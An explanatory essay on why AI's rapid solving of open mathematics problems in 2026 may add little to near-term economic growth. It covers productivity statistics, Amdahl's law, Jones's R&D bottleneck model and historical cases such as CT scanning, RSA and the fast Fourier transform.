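# Why AI gains in mathematics may not translate into economic growth: experiments, cost reduction and other bottlenecks

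## What is the argument, and which steps lie between a proof and economic growth?

During 2026, artificial intelligence (AI) systems solved many of the best-known open problems in mathematics, while productivity in the United States grew at close to its usual pace. One explanation is that research reaches the economy through a series of steps, and AI has sped up mainly the reasoning steps. Someone still has to run the experiment, build the product, bring its cost down and get people to use it. Economists call a step a bottleneck, or a weak link, when it limits the whole process and improving the other steps cannot make up for it.

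*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (Binder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often they appear in the titles and abstracts of papers in zbMATH Open, the main index of the mathematical literature. AI systems, or people relying heavily on them, resolved 32 of the top 100 in six months. Mathematicians had resolved fewer than that from 1992 to 2025 combined, and never more than four in a single year (1984 and 2008). Across the top 300, the historical pace was about 1 percent of problems a year. The ranking measures how much attention mathematicians pay to a problem, which may have little to do with what its solution is worth to anyone else.

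The work was also cheap. For the nine problems on which Binder had usable data, computing cost an average of about $110 per successful solution. Binder treated the Navier–Stokes problem, which cost roughly $2.7 million, as an outlier. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reported that the AI company OpenAI had shown that the problem's equations for fluid flow can sometimes "blow up".

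The $110 leaves out the many failed attempts. In October OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had posed to its model. The model fully solved 63 percent of the 372, according to *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), which is about one in every seventeen problems posed. At that rate, if failures cost as much as successes, Binder's average would rise to a little under $2,000. Even by Binder's deliberately low estimate, a human mathematician would need more than four months of full-time work.

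The economic side of the argument starts from labour productivity, or output per hour worked. Reuters reported the latest official estimate on 8 December in *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) contains the longer record, and *AI Productivity Growth Won’t Match the Computer Revolution*, by the economist Carl Benedikt Frey (2026), gives the rough figure for the computer boom.

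| Period | US labour productivity growth, percent a year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Since 1947 | 2.1 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Late 1990s and early 2000s | about 3 | Frey |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | 1.5 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| End of 2019 to mid-2026 | 2.1 | Bureau of Labor Statistics |
| Third quarter 2025 to third quarter 2026 | 2.4 | Reuters |

Productivity growth in the latest year was 0.3 percentage points above its long-run average. The first estimate for the same twelve months, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*, was 0.3 points lower than the revised figure, so a single revision can be as large as that gap.

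Economic growth looks stronger in the quarterly figures, but these swing a good deal. Productivity rose at an annualised 4.9 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Gross domestic product (GDP), the total value of what an economy produces, rose at 4.3 percent, up from 2.2 percent in the second quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). Productivity had risen even faster, at 5.2 percent, in the third quarter of 2025, before any of Binder's 32 solutions, and GDP growth fell to 0.2 percent the following quarter.

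AI appears in the recent economic figures as something companies buy. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) attributes the upward revision of GDP to consumer spending and business investment in software and the AI buildout. Economists interviewed in Marketplace's *What continued productivity growth might say about this economy* (2026) put the year's strong productivity down to solid output while hiring was weak and total hours grew slowly, and neither account involves a discovery made by AI.

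Still, the contrast is weaker evidence than it looks, because Binder's count begins in May 2026 and the productivity figures stop in September. Even an optimist would probably not expect a theorem to raise output within four months, so the figures are consistent with both the bottleneck explanation and most rival explanations. The argument therefore has to rest on the steps between a proof and economic growth.

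### Why mathematics came first

Mathematics is a formal field, meaning that reasoning or computation alone can check a result. In an empirical field, such as chemistry or medicine, researchers must test claims by measurement or experiment on the physical world. This difference affects how AI systems learn. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times, a checker marks each attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the model towards the attempts that passed. If the checker is a program, this cycle can run millions of times without human review. After training, a system can also produce a thousand candidate proofs and use the same checker to find one that holds.

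Jacob Hilton based a forecast on this point in *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written before the results of 2026. Researchers had needed relatively little effort to produce superhuman AI where success could easily be checked automatically, as in board games and video games. Hilton expected mathematics to follow once developers could generate enough suitable problems and reliably translate ordinary mathematical writing into formal language. Readers questioned the need for translation, because AI systems had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025, apparently without relying on formal proof. Hilton agreed about the Olympiad, but thought it had remained important to have known answers to check against, and these don't exist for problems that no human has solved.

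Formal checking fills that gap. Lean is a programming language in which a computer can verify every inference in a proof. On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted four pages announcing a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's model Claude. According to *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026), the formal proof that Alpöge published the same day runs to 17 million lines of Lean. No human referee could read that much, but a referee only has to make sure that the formal statement at the top really is the Riemann hypothesis. Binder puts the average cost of writing a solution out in Lean at $940 across 49 problems. This is often more than it cost to find the solution, but still cheap by the standards of almost any laboratory.

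A model that proposes a new alloy gets no such feedback until someone has made the alloy and tested its strength. Business tasks can be worse, because the results of a decision may take years to appear and may depend on many other things. Hilton expected companies to eventually collect this slow and expensive feedback for tasks that were valuable enough, and guessed that the need to do so would put the rest of the economy two to five years or more behind mathematics.

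### From a result to growth

Economic growth is the yearly rise in the goods and services an economy produces, adjusted for price changes. It can come from more hours worked or from more output per hour, which is called labour productivity. Between the end of 2019 and mid-2026, US business output outside farming grew 2.5 percent a year, of which hours contributed 0.4 percentage points and labour productivity 2.1. Labour productivity rises when workers get more equipment, even if nobody has learned anything new. Economists therefore also track total factor productivity, output relative to labour and capital combined, which comes closer to measuring the effect of better methods.

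A one-time advance raises output permanently but raises its growth rate only while the advance spreads. Suppose one makes every hour of work 10 percent more productive and takes ten years to spread. Growth runs about one percentage point higher for those ten years and then drops back, while output stays 10 percent above where it would have been. To keep growth high, research has to keep delivering such improvements at a faster rate than before. A burst of solved problems might therefore be very valuable and still leave the growth rate of the 2030s unchanged. The growth rate matters a great deal over time, since an economy growing at 2 percent a year doubles in 35 years and one growing at 10 percent doubles in a little over seven.

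Research and development (R&D) is the work of finding new knowledge and turning it into new products and processes. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from its first users to the rest of the economy. Before a result can come into wide use, someone has to turn it into an invention, test the invention and develop it into an affordable product.

For example, a theorist might calculate that dissolving a certain salt in the liquid between a battery's electrodes should make the battery charge faster. AI may now produce that result in an afternoon. To turn it into an invention, a chemist has to make the salt and build a cell that works with it. The cell must then survive repeated charging and discharging, and a thousand two-hour cycles take twelve weeks, no matter how good the calculation was. If the cell passes, a manufacturer must learn to make the salt by the ton, at a purity and price that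 beat the existing product. Carmakers then redesign their battery packs, and drivers buy the new cars as their old ones wear out, over a decade or more. The calculation has little effect on growth figures until these last stages.

If AI cuts the theorist's work from a year to a day, the whole sequence gets shorter by about a year. It may shorten further if better theory means fewer dead ends in the laboratory, but whether it does is one of the main points in dispute.

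### The argument in four premises

Put exactly, the bottleneck argument runs as follows.

1. Research raises economic growth only when its results pass through every step of the chain, from invention and testing to an affordable product and wide use.
2. AI's gains in formal fields speed up only some of these steps.
3. More reasoning cannot cheaply take the place of the steps that remain.
4. The remaining steps will not themselves become much faster soon.

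It follows that AI's gains in formal fields, however large, will add little to growth in the near term.

The first premise covers only growth that comes from research. AI can also raise output through office work that needs no new science, such as writing a company's software or answering its customers, so someone could accept all four premises and still expect AI to lift growth. The premise must also allow for results that skip a step. A faster algorithm, for example, requires no factory, though somebody has to put it into the programs that people use.

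EconoTimes' *AI's Economic Impact May Turn on Two Capability Thresholds* (2026) describes research scenarios in which AI takes over the non-physical part of scientific work. Output rises fifteenfold in computer science and statistics but only doubles in some other fields. This gap supports the second premise, but a doubling is not small. If empirical fields produced twice as many tested, usable results each year, we would need another reason, such as slow diffusion, to expect growth to barely change.

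Premises three and four are separate claims, and each could fail in the battery example. The third would be false if a simulation of the cell were reliable enough for manufacturers to skip the twelve weeks of cycling. When one input becomes abundant and another stays scarce, how much a field gains depends on how easily the first can replace the second, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. The fourth premise would be false if cycling were still necessary but AI-designed robots cycled a hundred thousand cells at once, or if some other improvement made the physical steps themselves quick and cheap.

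The conclusion is about when economic gains arrive and how large they are, so it doesn't imply that the mathematics is worthless. In *The Mathocalypse*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) knew of no direct practical implications of any of the results in OpenAI's October release, but insisted that mathematical progress eventually leads to progress in science and technology. A defender of the argument can agree with both claims, because "eventually" allows for a long delay.

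Several people defend the conclusion, on somewhat different grounds. Hilton thought it plausible that AI would be vastly superhuman in formal fields for several years while world GDP growth stayed below 10 percent a year, since formal results are not the main bottleneck in most experimental sciences. Frey expects AI to do less for productivity than the computer did, because it creates a bottleneck that earlier digital tools largely avoided. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Ben Moll and Alex Imas accept that an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way, but they call growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. That is about double the recent American rate, so it would be too strong to say they expect AI as a whole to add little to growth.

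On the other side, Moll and Imas cite Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, who has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 percent a year. They also cite Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose essay *Situational Awareness* raises the possibility of 30 percent a year or more within the decade. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects AI research to be the next field, after mathematics, in which AI advances rapidly.

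The fourth premise is the most disputed. Someone could accept that batteries need testing and factories need building, but still think AI will soon find ways to do both much faster, especially if it first speeds up the research that produces better AI. Hilton explicitly set that possibility aside by assumption. A reader replied that the argument might depend heavily on this assumption, and suggested that fully automating research engineering alone might make AI progress three times as fast. The word "soon" is also vague. Hilton had in mind a gap of several years, and Moll and Imas one of 10 to 15. A three-year delay in the arrival of very fast growth would matter much less than a fifteen-year delay.

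## How much does research speed up when only some of its steps become faster?

Suppose a battery project takes ten months, four for calculation and six for making and testing cells. If AI does the calculation instantly, the project still takes six months, so the team finishes five projects in the time it used to need for three. A better AI can't shorten the project further, because there is no calculation time left to save.

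Computer engineers call the general rule Amdahl's law. Let the project's original duration be 1, and let f be the share of it that AI makes S times faster. That part now takes f/S, the rest still takes 1 − f, and dividing the old duration by the new one gives the speed-up:

speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

As S grows, f/S shrinks towards zero, so the speed-up approaches but never exceeds 1/(1 − f). In the battery project, f is 0.4 and the limit is 1.67. In *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, Duraisamy uses the same 40 percent share and an AI that works 90 times faster, and gets a speed-up of about 1.65, close to that limit.

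Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made the argument against engineers who wanted to speed up computers by connecting many processors. Amdahl (1967) pointed out that about 40 percent of the instructions a computer executed were housekeeping, a share that had barely changed in ten years. Housekeeping seemed to be sequential, so extra processors would not help with it. Engineers might halve it but were unlikely to cut it to a third, which limited the machine to five to seven times its old speed. The paper contains no equations, and later writers supplied the formula.

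Duraisamy, who studies turbulence, applies the formula to whole fields of research. AI might be able to take over 90 percent of what slows down pure mathematics, which would make research there at most 10 times faster. In commercial aviation the share might be 30 percent, because people have to build prototypes, test them for thousands of hours and convince regulators, so research would become at most about 1.4 times faster. Both percentages are rough guesses for illustration.

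### Jones's model

Amdahl's law leaves out something that a research team would certainly do. When one step becomes cheap, the team can spend the savings on the others. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, includes this in a model of how AI changes the rate of progress per dollar of research spending. (Charles Jones, who has modelled the whole economy with Christopher Tonetti, is a different economist.)

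In the model a project consists of many tasks, and r is the amount of a given task that the team completes. The rate of progress is proportional to an average of these amounts:

average = (mean of r^θ)^(1/θ)

The parameter θ (theta) sets the type of average. θ = 1 gives the arithmetic average, where a surplus in one task makes up for a shortfall in another. θ = 0 gives the geometric average, and θ = −1 gives the harmonic average. As θ falls further, progress depends more and more on whichever task has the lowest output. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is 1/(1 − θ), so it equals one for the geometric average and one half for the harmonic.

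If two tasks each have an output of 1 and AI raises one output to infinity, the arithmetic and geometric averages also become infinite, but the harmonic average rises only to 2. Jones (2026) summarized this as "bottlenecks kill infinities" in *AI in Research & Development*, a talk at the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco.

The model's last two quantities are the share of tasks that machines can perform and how productive machines are at those tasks. "Machines" includes telescopes and centrifuges as well as AI. People can do every task, and a team uses a machine for a task only when the machine costs less for the same output. The team divides a fixed budget among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

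Now let AI become infinitely productive at a set of tasks that used to take up a share s of the budget. At θ = −1, the rate of progress rises to

1 / (1 − s)²

times its old level. The square comes from two separate gains, which we can call the direct gain and the budget gain.

The direct gain is the increase in progress before the team reallocates its budget. With a harmonic average, progress is inversely proportional to a sum in which each task's term is proportional to 1/r. If the team has divided its budget optimally, each task's share of that sum equals its share of spending. When the AI tasks' terms fall to zero, the sum shrinks by their share of spending, s, and progress rises by a factor of 1/(1 − s). This is Amdahl's law again, with spending in place of time.

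The budget gain arises because the team no longer has to pay for those tasks and can spread its whole budget over the remaining ones. Each remaining task then receives 1/(1 − s) times as much money as before. If prices stay the same, the team completes 1/(1 − s) times as much of each, so progress rises by that factor a second time.

American and OECD figures put labour at about two thirds of research spending, so Jones takes s = 1/3 for everything else. Each of the two gains is then a factor of 1.5, and together they multiply to 2.25. But much of that third pays for buildings, materials and instruments that AI can't replace. If AI covers only half of it, each gain is a factor of 1.2 and the total is 1.44.

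Most of the possible speed-up comes long before the machines become infinitely productive. With s = 1/3, machines that are ten times as productive speed up research by a factor of about 1.7, and machines that are a hundred times as productive speed it up by a factor of 2.04. Jones shows that for very small improvements, each 1 percent improvement in the machines raises progress by s percent, or about a third of a percent here.

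### Taking over human tasks

In the example so far, AI has only improved at tasks that machines already do. The gains are larger when it takes over tasks from people. If infinitely good machines take over a quarter of the human tasks, the tasks left to people account for 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 of the original spending, and the speedup is limited to 2² = 4 times. If the machines take over 90 percent, the remaining share is 1/10 × 2/3 = 1/15, and the limit rises to 15² = 225 times.

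These two figures assume that every machine in the laboratory, including instruments such as microscopes, becomes infinitely productive. Jones notes that the multiples are harder to reach if AI performs only some of the machine tasks, but doesn't quantify this. Using the same formula, we calculate that if half of the non-labour spending still goes on ordinary equipment that doesn't improve, the limit of 4 falls to 2.25 and the limit of 225 falls to about 18. Instruments could therefore still hold back a field that had automated nearly all of its human work.

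Automating more tasks without improving the machines also has a limited effect. In Jones's example, machines initially do half of the tasks on a third of the budget, which implies that they are four times as cost-effective as people. If they took over all the remaining tasks with the same advantage, progress would speed up by a factor of only 2.25.

Jones also asks what it would take to make a field progress ten times as fast, since economic growth rose by a factor of roughly 10 to 20 with the Industrial Revolution. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about half of the human tasks before this became possible. If AI took over 60 percent of the tasks, the machines would need to be about 100 times as productive as they are now, and if it took over 80 percent, about 10 times. By Jones's calculation, even an unlimited supply of what Amodei calls "geniuses in a datacenter" would not make a field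 progress ten times as fast if more than half of its human tasks had to happen outside a computer.

Suppose that reasoning, by people and computers together, accounts for 90 percent of spending in mathematics and 20 percent in some laboratory field (both shares are invented). Infinitely good reasoning would then speed up progress by a factor of up to 100 in mathematics and about 1.6 in the laboratory field. Jones makes the same contrast without these numbers. A superintelligence could seemingly "multiply progress enormously" in pure mathematics or software design, where cognition makes up nearly all of the tasks, but might accelerate progress only modestly in drug development or particle physics, where experiments are a large share.

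The formula can also be used to roughly check the research scenarios that EconoTimes described. At θ = −1, AI would have to take over about 74 percent of spending to produce the fifteenfold gain in computer science, and about 29 percent to produce the doubling in other fields.

### When money cannot buy time

The budget gain depends on being able to buy more of the slow steps. In the battery example, the team can use its savings to buy more test equipment, but each cell still needs twelve weeks of cycling. With a long list of salts to try, the team can run more tests at once and finish more each year. But extra equipment won't help if the team needs the result of one test to choose the next salt. In that case, only the direct gain is left, and the limits in the comparison above fall from 100 to 10 for mathematics and from 1.6 to 1.25 for the laboratory field.

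A step's share of the budget can also differ a lot from its share of the time. Twelve weeks of charging and discharging may cost little more than electricity and a place on the rack, so a calculation based on spending would give it little weight. The share of time is probably the better guide for estimating when a product will reach the market.

Wages and equipment prices may also change. Jones takes them as given, partly because research is only about 3 percent of the economy. That is reasonable for a single laboratory, but if every laboratory in a field tries to hire the same kind of technician at once, some of the freed money will go to higher wages.

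But the budget doesn't have to stay fixed. In the model, progress is proportional to spending, so if AI makes the existing budget produce 2.25 times as much progress, each extra dollar also produces 2.25 times as much. Companies and governments would then have a reason to spend more on research, which could raise total progress by more than the limit, but only where money can buy more of the scarce step.

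### How strong are the bottlenecks?

Nearly all of these figures assume θ = −1, and the evidence for that value is indirect. In *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) compared the citation impact of teams with the individual records of their members. They estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technological fields. According to Jones, θ was apparently below zero in every field and about −1 in the median field, so a team's success depended more on its weaker members than on its stronger ones.

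The estimate is based on differences between people, not machines, as Jones acknowledges. The work of two co-authors may combine differently from theoretical work and bench testing. The differences between scientists are also tiny compared with the improvements the model considers, so a value of θ that fits those differences may not hold for larger improvements. The outcome was measured in citations, which may be a poor measure of progress towards working batteries.

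This uncertainty matters more in some fields than in others. With infinitely good AI, the budget gain stays at 1/(1 − s) for other values of θ below zero, while the direct gain becomes 1/(1 − s) raised to the power 1/|θ|. The table gives these limits.

| Share of spending that AI covers | θ = −1/2 | θ = −1 | θ = −2 | No substitution at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 percent | 1.95 | 1.56 | 1.40 | 1.25 |
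| One third | 3.4 | 2.25 | 1.8 | 1.5 |
| 90 percent | 1,000 | 100 | 32 | 10 |

For a laboratory field where AI covers 20 percent of spending, the speed-up stays below 2 throughout. The case for a modest speed-up depends mainly on that share and weakens only if θ is very close to zero. At θ = −0.1 the limit is about 12, but an AI a thousand times better than today's machines would still speed up research by a factor of only about 3.

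Jones offers some historical evidence for a low θ. Inverting the matrix for a single large regression by hand would take an economist's working life, but a computer does it in a minute. Yet economics doesn't seem to have sped up by nearly that much. Similarly, telescopes and microscopes have extended human sight far beyond its natural range, but astronomers still struggle to explain dark matter.

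This evidence is weaker than it looks, because calculation may have been a small part of economists' work before computers. Nobody was spending a lifetime on one regression. If calculation was a small part, even a huge improvement in it would have had a small effect. Suppose it was 5 percent of the work and tasks combined as a geometric average, which puts no limit on how much improving one task can speed up the whole. A billionfold improvement in calculation would then have made economics about 2.8 times as fast. A change of that size might have gone unnoticed, since Jones concedes in the talk that it is hard to know how to measure the rate of progress in economics.

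Another test is whether failure at one task ruins the whole project, as a missing engine keeps a rocket from flying however good its other parts are. If it does, θ must be zero or lower. This supports the idea that every task is essential, but it is consistent with both a harmonic and a geometric average, and only the harmonic average puts a ceiling on how much research speeds up when some tasks become faster.

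Other researchers have chosen formulas without a ceiling. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, combine research tasks as a geometric average. If AI covers a third of the tasks and becomes a thousand times better, research effort rises tenfold, compared with about 2.2 times in Jones's model. They assume this average in a study of whether AI pushes companies towards radical or incremental inventions, so their choice isn't evidence against a ceiling.

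*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also uses a model with no ceiling. The model multiplies cognitive labour by physical inputs, with exponents of 0.7 and 0.3 chosen because labour accounts for about 70 percent of research spending. A thousandfold increase in cognitive labour then multiplies research effort by about 126, leaving aside a further exponent that the model applies to the total. With the same 70 percent share, Jones's formula gives a factor of at most about 11. The two approaches use almost the same spending data, so most of the disagreement comes from their assumptions about how easily reasoning can replace other inputs. This can't be estimated from a spending share in a single period.

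*AI in Science* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) models scientific output as the product of productivity in four stages: generating questions, generating ideas, designing candidates and testing them. In this model, better designs make each test more valuable, so doubling productivity in design doubles scientific output even if testing gets no faster. For example, if AI raises the share of candidate drugs that work from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10, the same number of tests yields ten times as many successes. This gain is limited because the success rate can't exceed 100%.

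Few studies directly estimate how well reasoning can substitute for other research inputs, and the results can depend heavily on the model used. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how easily researchers' work can replace computing power in AI research. In their baseline model the two were strong substitutes, so there was no bottleneck. When they accounted for the growing size of frontier experiments, the estimated elasticity of substitution fell to about zero, as in the last column of the table.

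### Shares can change

Amdahl's law and Jones's formula both start from the way people do research now. John Gustafson of Sandia National Laboratories made the classic objection to this in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* (1988), which reported on three physics simulations that ran on 1,024 processors. Between 0.4 and 0.8 percent of the work had to happen in sequence, so Amdahl's formula allowed a speed-up of at most about 200, but the measured speed-ups were between 1,016 and 1,021.

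The explanation is that people use faster computers to run larger problems, with a finer grid or more time steps. The parallel part of the work then grows while the sequential part stays about the same size. Gustafson compared the large run with the time a single processor would have needed for it. Amdahl's law still holds for a problem of fixed size.

Both calculations apply to research. A chemist who used to calculate the properties of ten salts might now calculate those of a million. The speed-up is enormous by Gustafson's measure, but battery cells still take as long to test, and drivers benefit only if the extra calculations lead to a better battery.

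Estimates of these shares can be far off. The top 100 mathematics problems in Binder's ranking were solved more than sixty times as fast during six months of 2026 as over the previous 34 years, far above the tenfold limit implied by Duraisamy's estimate of 90 percent. The comparison is loose, because it compares a short burst with a long-run average and AI companies spent freely on solving the problems. Still, it suggests that the part of the work only humans could do was much smaller than 10 percent, at least for solving problems that someone had already stated.

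Even a small amount of spending that AI doesn't cover has a large effect on the limit. At θ = −1, each halving of that spending quadruples the limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) includes this effect in a model of AI research where tasks are hard to substitute for one another, but the share that only humans can do shrinks as technology advances. In that model, strong bottlenecks can coexist with very fast progress as long as the share keeps shrinking. The model leaves out bottlenecks in computing power, so it doesn't cover cases where a physical input is the scarce one.

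Amdahl accepted something similar in 1967. He wrote that it was hard to foresee how engineers would overcome the existing bottlenecks, since easy ones would already have been removed, but that in the past "the successive obstacles have been hurdled". When an audience member asked whether AI might help to overcome bottlenecks, Jones replied that each step is the bottleneck until people get good at it, and then another step takes its place. Jones expected the largest effects in jobs already done entirely on a computer.

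Sometimes a new method removes a step. Working out a protein's three-dimensional structure could once take an entire PhD, but the AI system AlphaFold now predicts it in seconds. In the model, this moves a laboratory task into the share that AI covers. Duraisamy estimates that AlphaFold depended on data from about 100,000 PhD-years of earlier work, so few other laboratory steps may be ready to be replaced in this way. Designing a drug also still requires many experiments after the structure is known.

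New tools can also create work for people, as the economist Bronwyn Hall pointed out in a published discussion of Jones's paper. Computers took over key calculations in particle physics, yet people still do a large share of the field's important research tasks. A forecast that only subtracts tasks from the human share would leave out this new work.

Jones proposes measuring the shares directly by listing the tasks in a field and checking which of them AI can do reliably and more cheaply than people. In PaperBench, a test in which AI systems try to replicate 20 machine-learning papers, the job is divided into 8,316 separately graded tasks. When Jones wrote in 2025, the best system could do 21 percent of them, but that figure is now badly out of date. A similar list for a chemistry laboratory would have to include bench work, which is much harder to grade automatically.

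### The longer run

Substitution may also become easier with time. A laboratory with ten chemists and a fixed set of instruments can't do much this year with many more predictions. Over a decade, it can replace its equipment, hire different people and choose problems that suit the new tools. Estimates based on how today's teams work may therefore understate later gains. But even over the last fifty years, which is a long time to adapt, total factor productivity has only roughly tripled, while the amount of calculation that a dollar buys has grown about 10^17-fold, according to Jones.

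A second long-run effect works in the opposite direction. Jones's limits describe the speed-up immediately after AI improves, but in many fields progress gets harder as it accumulates. Evidence on both economic growth and computer chips suggests that it takes more and more research to maintain the same percentage rate of improvement. Jones represents this with a parameter φ. If φ is below one, a one-time speed-up in research raises the growth rate at first, but the boost fades. If φ were −1, research that became permanently 2.25 times as productive would eventually make the field about 1.5 times as advanced as it would otherwise have been, but the field would be growing no faster.

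Even a modest acceleration would make people much richer if it lasted. Jones calculates that if total factor productivity growth rose from 1.8 to 2.6 percent a year, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years. Growth would then be 1.44 times as fast, which matches the limit for AI that covers half of the non-labour spending. But the whole economy would grow that much faster only if research sped up in most industries, since slow-improving industries hold back the average. To keep growth at 2.6 percent for that long, AI would also have to keep taking over new research tasks as the effect of the earlier ones faded.

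## How do results in mathematics come to be used in the economy?

Faster progress in mathematics raises economic growth only if people outside mathematics use the results. Patents are one way to measure how often this happens. A patent lists earlier work related to the invention, sometimes including scientific papers, and those papers cite earlier papers.

*The Dual Frontier* (Ahmadpoor and Jones, 2017) traced citations among 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles. A paper that a patent cites directly has a distance of 1. If no patent cites a paper but a distance-1 paper does, its distance is 2, and so on. Among papers with at least one citation, 80 percent were connected to a later patent, usually at a distance of 2 to 4. The connection was much more widespread than the researchers had expected, according to Kellogg Insight, their business school's magazine.

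Mathematics was among the fields farthest from patents, while nanotechnology and computer hardware were among the closest. A typical theorem therefore reaches inventors, if at all, through papers in other fields such as physics or computer science.

The measure can understate or overstate how much inventions depend on mathematics. It misses many uses because patent law excludes mathematical formulas as such, companies don't patent much of their software, and engineers don't cite Newton when they use calculus. But researchers sometimes cite a paper out of courtesy, so a chain of four citations from an invention to a theorem doesn't prove that the invention needed the theorem. Distance also counts only the steps in the chain, so we have to look at individual cases to find out how many years or dollars were involved.

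### Two slow cases and two fast ones

The CT scanner, which shows a slice through the body, is a standard example of a long delay. An X-ray beam enters the body with intensity I₀ and leaves with a lower intensity I. The ratio gives the total absorption along the beam's path:

−ln(I/I₀) = ∫ μ ds

Here μ is how strongly the tissue at each point absorbs X-rays. A single beam can't show where along its path a tumour lies. In 1917 the mathematician Johann Radon proved that the totals along all the lines through a slice determine μ at every point, and gave a formula for recovering it. Godfrey Hounsfield's team at the British company EMI scanned its first patient in 1971, 54 years later.

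Radon's paper did little to bring this about. The physicist Allan Cormack worked out the mathematics again, published it in 1963 and 1964 to almost no response, and learned about Radon only years later. Hounsfield's first scanner didn't use Radon's formula either. One of his early laboratory scans took nine days to collect 28,000 measurements, and a large computer took another two and a half hours to turn them into a picture. Nobody could have built a useful scanner in 1917 without electronic detectors and computers, so an even earlier proof wouldn't have helped.

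Number theory took longer to be applied. In 1763 Leonhard Euler published a theorem about remainders that now underlies RSA, an encryption method that Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman invented in 1977. The receiver picks two large prime numbers p and q, publishes their product n together with a number e, and keeps secret a number d chosen so that ed leaves remainder 1 when divided by (p − 1)(q − 1). To send a message m, written as a number, the sender computes the remainder of m^e after division by n. The receiver raises that remainder to the power d and divides by n, and Euler's theorem guarantees that the new remainder is m. An eavesdropper who could factor n into p and q could work out d, but no one has published a fast way to do that on an ordinary computer.

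Nobody in the eighteenth century needed to exchange secrets with strangers over a network. RSA encryption was invented in 1977, but it took almost two decades to reach ordinary consumers because online shopping had to come first.

Linear programming came into commercial use within a few years. It finds the best plan, such as the cheapest mix of foods that provides enough of each nutrient, when the goal and all the limits are linear. George Dantzig developed the simplex method to solve such problems in 1947, while working on planning for the US Air Force. In a test that autumn, a diet problem with 77 foods and nine nutritional requirements took clerks with desk calculators about 120 days of work. By the early 1950s, oil companies were using linear programming to blend petrol, and computers were beginning to do the arithmetic.

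The fast Fourier transform (FFT) spread even faster. A Fourier transform splits a signal into its frequencies. Computing it directly takes about N² steps for N samples, while the algorithm that James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965 takes about N log N. For a million samples, this cuts a trillion steps to about 20 million, a factor of 50,000. The physicist Richard Garwin had pressed for the program partly because it could help detect Soviet nuclear tests from seismic recordings. The FFT now runs in every MRI scanner and mobile phone, as Maier (2026) notes in *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims*.

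Both of these fast cases had an earlier, slow version. Leonid Kantorovich worked out much of linear programming in the Soviet Union in 1939, to help a plywood factory, but Soviet planners largely ignored it for about twenty years. Carl Friedrich Gauss found essentially the same algorithm as Cooley and Tukey around 1805, while calculating the orbits of asteroids, and it had almost no effect. The later mathematics was similar, but Dantzig had a customer who wanted the answer, and Cooley and Tukey had both a customer and computers that could use the method immediately.

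These histories are a biased sample, because people write about the theorems that were put to use. We can't infer from them how long a typical theorem takes to be applied, and many theorems probably never are outside mathematics. The histories do suggest that a faster supply of proofs would have done little for CT or encryption, where other things were missing. It could have helped Garwin, who had the data and the computer but not the algorithm.

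### Would a better theorem speed up linear programming?

Several of AI's recent results are in areas of mathematics that businesses already use. *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News* (Kalai, 2026) reports that on 24 November 2026 OpenAI released two major results on linear programming and a solution to a related problem about games. Airlines, refineries and delivery companies solve linear programs every day, so the users and computers needed to apply such results already exist.

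The first result is about the simplex method. The possible plans in a linear program form a many-sided shape, and the traditional simplex method moves along its edges from corner to corner until it reaches the best plan. The polynomial Hirsch conjecture was that any two corners are connected by a reasonably short path along the edges. OpenAI's model disproved it, so no version of the method that only moves between corners can be fast on every problem.

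The mathematician Sophie Huiberts thinks this result has limited practical relevance. In *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, Huiberts cites an AI system's figure of 10^(10^19) dimensions for the smallest shape in the construction. More importantly, real simplex software doesn't stay on the corners. One common trick is to shift the limits of the problem slightly, and Huiberts and colleagues had already shown that a simplex method with this trick is always reasonably fast. Together, the two results prove that the trick helps, which programmers already knew from experience.

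The second result is a strongly polynomial algorithm. An algorithm is polynomial if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. Leonid Khachiyan showed in 1979 that linear programs have such an algorithm, but its guaranteed limit on the number of arithmetic operations grows with the number of digits in the data. A price of 3.14159 could therefore take more operations than a price of 3. In a strongly polynomial algorithm, the limit depends only on the number of variables and constraints.

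This result settles one of the most important questions in optimization, but it probably won't change practice much by itself. Most solvers store each number in a fixed 64 bits, so extra digits rarely slow them down. A polynomial-time algorithm can also still be very slow, since the exponent could be 300 rather than 3.

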